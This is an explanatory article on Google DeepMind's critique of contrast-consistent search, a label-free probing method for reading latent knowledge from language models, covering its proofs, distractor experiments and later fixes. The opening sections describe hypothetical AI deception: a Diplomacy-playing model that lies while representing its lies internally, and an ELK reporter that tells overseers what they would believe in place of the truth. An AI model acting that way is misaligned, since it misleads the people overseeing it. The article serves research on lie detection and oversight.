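# Google DeepMind's critique of unsupervised knowledge discovery in language models

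## The problem of latent knowledge and the method the paper tested

Large language models absorb a good deal of information about the world by learning to predict text, and some of it may never appear in what they write. Researchers call such information latent knowledge. Unsupervised knowledge discovery is the attempt to extract it from a model's internal computations without using examples labeled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a leading method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature is most salient, rather than knowledge. By their account, this feature is the property along which a model's internal activity varies most strongly, and it may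 have nothing to do with the truth.

Whether a language model can know or believe anything is disputed. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They care that something in those weights produces consistently successful predictions, and that people would like access to it.

### Why a model's answers are not enough

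Asking a language model a question may not reveal what it knows, because training seldom rewards truth as such. A model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, as Burns and colleagues point out, and a chatbot rewarded for holding people's attention may learn to write compelling falsehoods. Human raters can correct some of this, but only where they can tell that an answer is wrong. Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, because it comes from the training objective and the model may be capable of answering correctly.

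A model could also mislead on purpose. Burns and colleagues give the example of Diplomacy, a board game in which players benefit from lying to one another. A system that learns to win might lie skilfully while still representing internally that it is lying. Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the critique, started from the more ordinary worry that developers train models to perform well without fully understanding how the models do it. Developers can ask a model for its reasons, but they would like a way to check the reply that doesn't rely on more of the model's output.

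Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the general problem and gave its standard illustration. They imagine a security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage looks good. The footage may look good because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. If there was tampering, the predictor must in some sense have registered it, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal such facts when people cannot check the answer.

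A natural first attempt is to attach a question-answering component, the reporter, to the predictor and train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues show why this may fail. One reporter that would pass the training is the "direct translator", which translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country". Another is the "human simulator", which uses only the actions and the predicted footage to predict what a person watching would believe. The two give identical answers on the training cases, so the training score can't distinguish them. But if a sophisticated theft leaves flawless footage, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is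 safe. When the training data contains human mistakes, the simulator even scores better than the translator because it reproduces them. In *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of this work, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Labels cause the same trouble for anyone who looks inside a model directly. A label records what the person who wrote it believes, but training a detector of the model's knowledge would require labels for what the model knows, and there is no well-defined way to produce them. In a companion post to their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that researchers easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows and what it does know. All three can differ on a question that most people get wrong. The researcher may hold the misconception, assume that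 the model has some other view, and be mistaken about that too. Varma also observed that as systems get stronger, measuring their performance becomes easier than learning the reasons behind it, so labels are unavailable in the cases where the risk is highest.

CCS was attractive because a method that needs no labels would avoid all this, and it is most attractive for the hardest versions of ELK. In a later edit to the post, Farquhar and colleagues granted that in many average cases supervised training is probably feasible and a good place to start.

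### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS trains a probe without changing the language model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing a text. CCS starts with a set of questions that have two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?"

One first writes out each question twice, once with each answer:

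- x⁺: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x⁻: "Are cats mammals? No"

The two texts form a contrast pair. For film reviews, the opposite answers might be "positive" and "negative". Researchers then run both texts through the model and record the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last token (the final word or word fragment) in a chosen layer.

These activations differ for two main reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one of the statements is true while the other is false. A probe that merely read off the final word would satisfy every requirement that CCS imposes later on, so Burns and colleagues first try to erase that difference by normalisation. They subtract from each "Yes" activation the average μ⁺ of all the "Yes" activations, and treat the "No" activations in the same way with their own average μ⁻. They also rescale the results, a step they regard as less essential. In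 the version that Farquhar and colleagues give, the divisor is the standard deviation σ of each half:

z⁺ = (φ(x⁺) − μ⁺) / σ⁺  and  z⁻ = (φ(x⁻) − μ⁻) / σ⁻

The subtraction removes what all the "Yes" texts have in common. It leaves whatever varies from question to question, including whether the appended answer is right and any other property on which the questions differ.

The probe turns each normalised activation z into a number between 0 and 1:

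p(x) = sigmoid(θ·z + b)

Here θ holds one weight for each number in the activation vector, θ·z is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The intended reading of p(x) is the probability that the text x is true. Training adjusts θ and b so as to minimise a loss, the sum of two penalties averaged over all the pairs:

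consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one, as they should. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy this loss perfectly but be useless, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. The confidence loss would also fail on its own, because a probe could satisfy it by giving zero to both.

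| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which biases the probe downwards. If the probe had to give every text the same number, the best choice would be 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this bias, so in their own experiments they replaced the term with a symmetric one, the square of the smallest among p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

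After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). They may not agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

average prediction = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is 0.85. CCS sorts questions into two groups by whether this average is above or below 0.5.

The method must still determine which group means "Yes", and the loss cannot be used for this because it is the same for a set of answers and its exact opposite. The first two rows of the table have the same loss, though cats are mammals in one and not in the other. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the one with the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires labels and guarantees a score of at least 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels, in principle.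 If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the compound "both are true" must be false. The group in which the model places that compound is the false one. This works only if the model handles such compounds correctly.

### What the method was supposed to exploit, and how well it did

The case for CCS rests on two hypotheses. The first is that if a model represents knowledge at all, it probably does so as degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. The second is that few other features in the model behave this way, so a search for consistency should find knowledge or at worst a short list of candidates. Farquhar and colleagues regard CCS as one of a family of possible methods in which researchers choose a property that knowledge should have, state it mathematically, and search the activations for a feature that fits. For CCS, this property is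 consistency under negation.

They had reservations about even the first hypothesis, because keeping a large body of beliefs consistent with probability theory takes so much computation that they doubted advanced systems would do it. CCS requires only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, so it depends mostly on the second hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues had already considered consistency checks as an aid to ELK. They suspected that a bad reporter could learn to appear consistent, though they did not think their argument was conclusive. Burns and colleagues set the worst case aside and treated the problem as an empirical one, on which experiments with existing models could make progress.

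Their experiments covered six models and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They mainly compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which asks the model directly and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, adjusted so that both answers come up equally often. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot answering. These averages exclude the model T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which suggested that the direction it had found was not specific to one dataset.

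The result closest to the purpose of ELK came from a misleading prefix, a series of absurd answers placed before each question. One answer had the 1992 Olympics taking place on the moon. With this prefix, the zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, which uses the same model's internal activations, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix made little difference to most of the other models, and Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect to the misleading one, so the drop may have come more from the strangeness of the input than from the model imitating false answers. They did not test models that actively lie because they lacked a suitable set-up.

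Comparing CCS with methods that lack a consistency loss helps show how much of this success comes from that loss. Burns and colleagues tested one such method. They reasoned that the two halves of a contrast pair are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so the difference z⁺ − z⁻ should mainly reflect truth. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction of greatest variation, to these differences and sorted the questions by which side of zero they fell on. This averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that truth is a salient feature and easy to find. Other researchers had questioned the role of the consistency loss because of results like this before the 2023 critique.

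Farquhar and colleagues adopted PCA as a comparison method and added k-means, which sorts the same differences into two clusters of nearby points. Neither method uses labels in training or involves probabilities or negation. For both, as for CCS, they checked accuracy to decide which side counts as true.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the label-free methods with an upper and a lower baseline. The upper baseline is logistic regression, a simple classifier that receives the activations of both halves together with the correct labels. Its accuracy averaged 83.7% in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, so CCS had closed roughly a quarter of the gap between zero-shot answering and supervised training. Farquhar and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, which makes it a generous upper baseline. The lower baseline is an untrained probe with random weights. They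 also ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. Reporting only the lowest-loss run can hide how often the method settles on something else.

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and Zachary Kenton contributed equally to the critique and are listed in random order. They worked at Google DeepMind, as did Vladimir Mikulik and Rohin Shah; Johannes Gasteiger was at Google Research. The group originally wanted to use CCS to build a deception detector that would elicit what a model knows, compare it with what the model states, and flag any discrepancy. Varma recalled that they were at first "pretty optimistic". According to the companion post, they spent a lot of time trying to make CCS work well enough for this. They kept finding cases where it did much worse than they had expected,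 and they began to ask whether the loss gave any reason to expect CCS to find knowledge.

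## Proofs that the consistency loss fits any feature

Two short proofs by Farquhar and colleagues each show that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss while sorting the questions by any yes/no property. Whether the correct answer is "Yes" is only one such property.

### A perfect score for every set of answers

Let h be a yes/no property of the questions, written as 1 or 0. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that gives each question q the outputs

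p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

This probe has a loss of zero, and its average prediction is exactly h(q). To prove it, one puts the outputs into the formulas:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

average prediction = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Both penalties are squares, so no probe can do better than zero.

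Suppose somebody adds the word "banana" to the end of both texts for two questions, and "shed" for two others. One probe could answer correctly, and another could answer "Yes" whenever the added word is "banana". The table gives each probe's outputs for the "Yes" text, then the "No" text.

| Question | Added word | Correct answer | Truth probe | Banana probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
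| Is Paris in Spain? | banana | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is ice frozen water? | shed | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is the Moon a star? | shed | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every pair of outputs contains one 1 and one 0, so both probes have zero loss. So does any other way of answering. Four questions have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of answers, and all 16 have zero loss, though only one is correct. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers.

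This happens because the loss compares the two halves of each pair but not one question with another. Anyone who believes that cats are mammals should also believe that cats are animals, but the CCS loss has no term that links these beliefs.

### Intermediate probabilities and the symmetric loss

A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches those values. Theorem 2 therefore starts from any probe p, however uncertain, and any target set of answers g. It defines a new probe p′ that keeps p's two outputs wherever p's answer matches g and replaces each output with 1 minus itself wherever it doesn't. The new probe gives exactly the answers in g and has the same loss as p.

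In symbols, if f(q) is the original probe's answer,

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

The sign ⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two properties holds. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to probabilities by defining a ⊕ b as (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a. This equals a when b is 0, and 1 − a when b is 1, which is the flipping just described.

Take a pair for which the probe outputs 0.8 and 0.3, and flip it:

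| | p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Average prediction | Answer | Symmetric loss | Original loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| After | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | No | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |

The last column shows why Theorem 2 needs the symmetric loss. The original confidence term squares the smaller of the two outputs, which is 0.3 before the flip and 0.2 after it, so it would favor "No" here for a reason unrelated to the question. The symmetric term also includes one minus each output, and flipping leaves that set of four numbers unchanged.

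Fabien Roger, who tested CCS earlier in 2023, had already noticed this bias, which makes 0.4 the best constant output. Under the symmetric loss, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good. Theorem 1 holds with either loss.

### What the proofs leave open

Neither theorem shows that CCS will find a probe for bananas. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe may not exist, because a CCS probe can only use a weighted sum of the activations, and that training may find a different one even if it does. Which probe training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation algorithm, and the researchers saw no robust argument that any of these would favour knowledge. The proofs therefore remove one reason for trusting CCS, the idea that its loss singles out knowledge, but whether CCS works has to be tested by experiment.

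Limiting the probe to a weighted sum excludes two of the 16 sets of answers, all "Yes" and all "No". After normalisation, the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations both average zero, so θ·z + b averages b over each group. A probe that confidently answered "Yes" to everything would need this quantity to be positive for every "Yes" text and negative for every "No" text, so b would have to be both positive and negative. The limit still allows the banana probe, whose outputs are high for half of the texts in each group.

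*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had already tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using simple factual sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and the method guarantees at least 50%. Some of these probes were small neural networks, which can separate two groups even after normalisation has given them the same average. At the model's last layer, one such probe had learned to detect negation. It gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035, although only about half of each kind were true.

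Linear probes did little better. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the two philosophers' shorter account of the work, reports accuracies of 53% to 56% and losses of 0.002 to 0.004. The choice of model may partly explain the low accuracy. LLaMA generates text word by word with a single network, and CCS had reached only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model of that type in the original experiments. But a weak model would not explain why the loss was so low when accuracy was close to chance.

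Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that stricter consistency checks would not be enough. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one. The same holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed". Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of these alternatives to truth, but they expected many to remain. Their argument is less exact than Theorem 1 but covers more methods, because the theorem applies only to the loss that CCS uses.

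### Why normalisation does not block the banana probe

When Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" to film reviews, CCS often sorted the reviews by the added word. Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, thought this should be impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "banana" would output 1 for both. The consistency loss would then be [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1, the worst possible value.

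Rohin Shah replied that the probe detects a combination, the XOR of the added word and the appended answer:

| Text ends in | "Banana" present | "No" present | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No, banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column contains the outputs that Theorem 1 gives for the property "ends in banana". The two halves of each pair get opposite values, so the loss is zero.

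Marks then pointed out that normalisation is supposed to erase the appended answer, which should leave nothing to combine with the added word. Shah replied that the language model has already computed the combination and stores it along a separate direction in its activations. The XOR is 1 for half of the "Yes" texts and half of the "No" texts, so subtracting each group's average doesn't remove it. Normalisation thorough enough to erase every such combination would also erase truth, the feature that CCS is meant to find, because truth is a combination of the same form. For example, whether "the sentiment is positive" is true of a film review depends on the combination of the review's sentiment and the appended word.

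All this assumes that a linear probe can read the XOR, but a probe that can read each feature separately may not be able to. If the four cases in the table are the corners of a square, the two with an XOR of 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A line can get at most three corners right, or 75%. To do better, the probe needs another direction in the activations.

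Marks found it very implausible that models would represent the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features. They would have to store vastly more than researchers had supposed, and it would be hard to explain why probes trained on one kind of text often work on another. For example, if a researcher trained a probe for truth using only statements about geography, truth and the XOR of truth with "is about geography" would carry the same information on those statements, so the probe would learn a mixture of the two. If the two were equally salient, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50% on other subjects.

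Marks ran an experiment to prove Shah wrong. He took statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", together with negated versions, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on labeled activations from the 14th layer of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes predicted the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, though the model has no obvious use for it. Accuracy stayed at that level after he subtracted the average activations of the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with the two halves of its contrast pairs. Variants that used "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" gave the same result, and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

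When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the name and the negation but could not exceed 75% accuracy on their XOR, so the extra direction came from something the model had learned. The XOR was also much less salient than the name or the negation. In a PCA, the negation appeared along the first principal component and the name along the third, while the XOR only began to appear at the sixth. Another researcher ran a similar test on a different model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews as one of the features, and got no more than 75%, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

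The reason a model would store such combinations is also unsettled. They could arise by accident in any large network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that even randomly initialised networks let linear probes read many functions of the input, including ones that a trained network does not use. The shuffled-weights test is evidence against pure accident in Marks's case. Roger found readable XORs in small random networks only when the input repeated each feature many times. Marks leaned towards the explanation that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with the XOR, and that the probe adds up these weak signals. Others suggested that the model may represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe could pick up this interference.

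Shah thought the combinations might be useful. If a model has separate directions for two features and their XOR, its later layers can obtain any yes/no function of the two with a weighted sum. The combinations may require fewer resources than Marks feared. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network in which a single layer computes whether each pair of features is present together, for many more pairs than it has neurons. Since a ⊕ b = a + b − 2(a and b), a probe that can read two features and their conjunction can also read their XOR. This shows only that a network could represent such combinations with relatively few neurons, not that trained language models compute them in this way.

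If any of these accounts is right, combinations should be less salient than the features they combine, which would help explain why ordinary probes still work on new kinds of text. CCS differs because its normalisation step removes the most obvious feature, the appended answer, by design. CCS could then pick out any of the XORs that involve this answer, and truth is only one of them. Marks's experiment is evidence that linear probes can express the unwanted classifiers, but not that CCS would choose them, because he trained his probes with labels.

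### How little the consistency term adds

If the consistency loss does not single out knowledge, something else must explain CCS's good results. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, credited the contrast pairs. From the results published by Burns and colleagues, he calculated that PCA on the differences between the two halves of each pair achieved 97% of CCS's accuracy. Linear discriminant analysis, which they had used to look for a direction that separates the differences into two groups, achieved 98%. These percentages somewhat overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because every method is guaranteed 50% accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 50%, PCA still achieved over 90% of what CCS did. Emmons suspected that the remaining gap might come from the constant b, which CCS can adjust and the other methods lack.

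Farquhar and colleagues checked whether CCS and PCA also give the same answers to individual questions. Two methods with accuracies a and b whose errors are independent should agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions. If both are 80% accurate, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every case they examined. That threshold is easy to exceed, because two methods that read the same activations will probably get many of the same questions wrong. Stronger evidence comes from their comparison across the layers of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, where PCA and k-means were at least as accurate as CCS with ordinary prompts.

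Roger's experiments also cast doubt on the consistency term. On questions that the probe had not seen in training, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the value for a probe that always outputs 0.4. Such probes often called both halves of a pair true, or both false, yet their accuracy remained high. Their accuracy on new questions therefore can't depend on being consistent there. He also trained a series of probes on UnifiedQA, each barred from using the directions that the earlier ones had found. Removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and 20 successive probes did nearly as well as the first. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which one reflects the model's beliefs. One of the creators of CCS replied that many different boundaries can separate two well-spaced clusters, so the probes might all be sorting the questions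 in the same way, which Roger's results do not rule out.

Nor is PCA as indifferent to consistency as the comparison suggests. Emmons reports a calculation by Nora Belrose that makes the connection. Let X and Y be the scores that a direction assigns to the two halves of a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E denotes the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, much like the confidence loss. The last is large when the two halves have opposite scores, much like the consistency loss. PCA therefore looks for the feature that varies most among those that reverse between the two halves of a pair. Truth reverses in this way, but so does the XOR of "banana" and the appended answer.

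The similarity between CCS and PCA thus doesn't prove that consistency is irrelevant, but it does suggest that the two methods share a weakness. Recent tests support this. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared both with other methods on Llama 3.1 models, using texts that could be sorted in two ways. Most of the methods found the more salient property even when the prompt clearly asked for the other one.

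## Experiments with distracting features in the prompt

The proofs don't show which feature a label-free method will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing only the wording of the prompt. In three of their four experiments, the change added a distractor, a salient feature unrelated to the right answer. In the first two, they assigned the distractor at random and scored each probe against both the correct labels, which gives its ground-truth accuracy, and the distractor. A probe that tracked the distractor perfectly would score 100% against it but only about 50% against the correct labels.

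The DeepMind team used three models. The largest was Chinchilla, whose activations they read at layer 30 of 80. The other two were T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied, and T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B with further training to follow instructions. The main datasets were IMDb (film reviews to classify as positive or negative), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (short texts, each with two possible topics to choose from). The 50 runs of CCS on each task differed only in the probe's random starting weights, so any disagreement among them means that the loss did not determine which feature the probe found.

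### Random words

The ordinary IMDb prompt is a review followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and one of the two answers. The modified version adds "Banana" to the end of both prompts in each contrast pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest.

With the ordinary prompt, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their ground-truth accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. A substantial number of the CCS runs did the same, with 100% accuracy, and the other runs did not find the sentiment either. The sentiment was still present in the activations. A plot of the three main directions of variation showed the reviews grouped by both added word and sentiment, with the added word more prominent, and logistic regression trained on correct labels still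 worked well.

Results on BoolQ were similar, although accuracy was not high even with the ordinary prompt. DBpedia was an exception. With Chinchilla, the correct choice lay along the first principal component and the added word along the second, so PCA and k-means still gave mostly correct answers. CCS found the correct choice in some runs and the added word in others. This fits the claim that the methods find the most salient feature, which on DBpedia happened to be the correct choice.

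T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracy, but on DBpedia all the label-free methods were near chance with either prompt, though logistic regression could solve the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, but some CCS runs still learned to detect them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that training on instructions makes the activations more robust.

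### A character's opinion

Real datasets rarely contain anything as odd as a stray "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies. The review is followed by Alice's randomly chosen opinion that it is positive or negative, and then by the question "What do you think?" The prompt ends with "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

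On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups, and the problem appeared in every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined. One mention of Alice's view was also enough to cause the problem in T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL required more mentions, so they varied the number from zero to seven and used five in their main test of this model. Even with five, CCS found her opinion in only some runs.

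The wording somewhat favors the critique, because if everybody copies Alice, agreeing with her is a sensible way to continue "I think it is". The experiment shows that the probes stopped tracking the review's sentiment, but not whether they tracked Alice's belief or only whether two words matched.

In the third experiment, the prompt never gives Alice's opinion on the text to be classified. It contains three worked examples from DBpedia in which she picks a topic. She is always right in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she picks the wrong topic whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". A fourth text follows, with the words "Alice says" and one of the two choices. Half of the final texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which side of a probe meant "correct",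 so that a probe matching Alice's answers would score near zero on companies.

Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the correct answer for other topics, so they had not simply failed. The remaining CCS probes mostly gave correct answers on all topics, as did PCA and k-means. A plot of the activations showed a clear division between companies and other topics, which Farquhar and colleagues took as a sign that PCA and k-means were also vulnerable. But the accuracy of these two methods had hardly suffered, so the plot is much weaker evidence against them than the first two experiments.

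The effect did not appear in the smaller models. With both prompts, T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on all topics, while T5-11B scored much higher on companies than on other topics, where it scored about 60%. This was probably because T5-11B's probes had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. A probe that matches Alice's answer also may not be making an error, since the final line reports what she says and the probe could be judging that line correctly.

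### Ordinary changes of wording

The fourth experiment planted nothing. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared three prompts that a researcher might plausibly choose:

- The default prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
- The "literal" prompt first adds instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
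- The "professor" prompt presents the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. The creators of TruthfulQA had found that this text improved the answers that models write.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B stayed mostly at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such instructions. This is debatable, because instructions to avoid myths could change what the model computes about a question. They make a stronger practical point, which is that someone without labels cannot measure which prompt gives the best accuracy, and the CCS loss is not a principled basis for choosing one.

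### Why CCS favors salient features

The experiments show that CCS often finds salient features, although its loss has no term for salience. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this to the confidence term. To push a probability towards 0 or 1, the probe must make the weighted sum θ·z far from zero. If the weights cannot grow, it can only do this by pointing θ along a direction in which the activations vary a lot.

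Schouten and Bloom trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each term of the CCS loss removed in turn. On five datasets where full CCS scored 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone reached only 60% to 70%. The consistency term did poorly by itself even when they used other means to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probes trained with only the confidence term pointed largely along the first principal component, while those trained with only the consistency term had almost no weight on the leading components. A direction with little variation can satisfy the consistency term trivially, because both of its probabilities stay close to 0.5. CCS therefore has to favor salient directions to work, which also leads it to pick up distractors.

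Schouten and Bloem also found a distractor that occurred naturally in COPA, a dataset of everyday cause and effect. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on COPA and reached 68% in its best run. They replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of each pair oppose each other along them, and two directions stood out. They read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first and saw that it tracked whether an event was pleasant. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Because the pleasantness distractor was already in the data, it is harder to dismiss the planted distractors as artificial.

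Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity checks for future methods, based on the design of their own experiments. An evaluator modifies the prompts and measures accuracy on features other than knowledge as well as on the correct labels. Passing these checks would not be enough to show that a method finds knowledge, because an evaluator can only measure distractors that somebody has thought of. The researchers expect better methods to avoid distractors as crude as "banana" but still be vulnerable to subtler ones. Ranking the directions helps a little, since several strong directions suggest that the pairs differ in more than one way. But identifying the second direction on COPA as the useful one still required correct labels.

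### Removing distractors before training

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix that changes the normalisation step but not the probes. For each contrast pair, they average the activations of the two halves. This cancels features that reverse between the halves, including truth, and keeps features they share, such as a final "banana". They then cluster the averages, which should put the "banana" pairs in one group and the "shed" pairs in another. Within each group, they normalise the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.

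This works because the troublesome feature is the XOR of the added word and the appended answer. Among the "banana" pairs alone, every "Yes" text has the same value of this feature, so subtracting the average removes it:

| Text ends in | XOR | After ordinary normalisation | After cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, banana | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| No, banana | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Yes, shed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
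| No, shed | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The table leaves out division by the standard deviation. The normalisation preserves information about truth because each group contains both true and false "Yes" texts. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. If it did, the clustering could separate questions by their answers, and the normalisation would then remove the information about truth too.

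The main tests used Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The third test compared the default, literal and professor prompts on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements, because Laurito and colleagues considered too many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. The table gives average accuracy against the correct labels:

| Test | CCS | CCS, cluster normalisation | PCA | PCA, cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
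|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Default prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Literal prompt | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Professor prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

The repair recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words, and it usually helped on the five other models too. In the test with Alice's stated opinion, it helped CCS but barely helped PCA, and it made the results worse on one model, Phi-2. Ordinary CCS was also less affected by Alice's opinion across these models than the 2023 results suggest.

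Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues explain that there was no distractor to remove, and that the prompt changes the kind of knowledge the model represents. But the instructions may only have made the correct answers more salient. A supervised probe reached 81% with every wording (last column of the table), so the correct answers were about equally easy to read from the activations.

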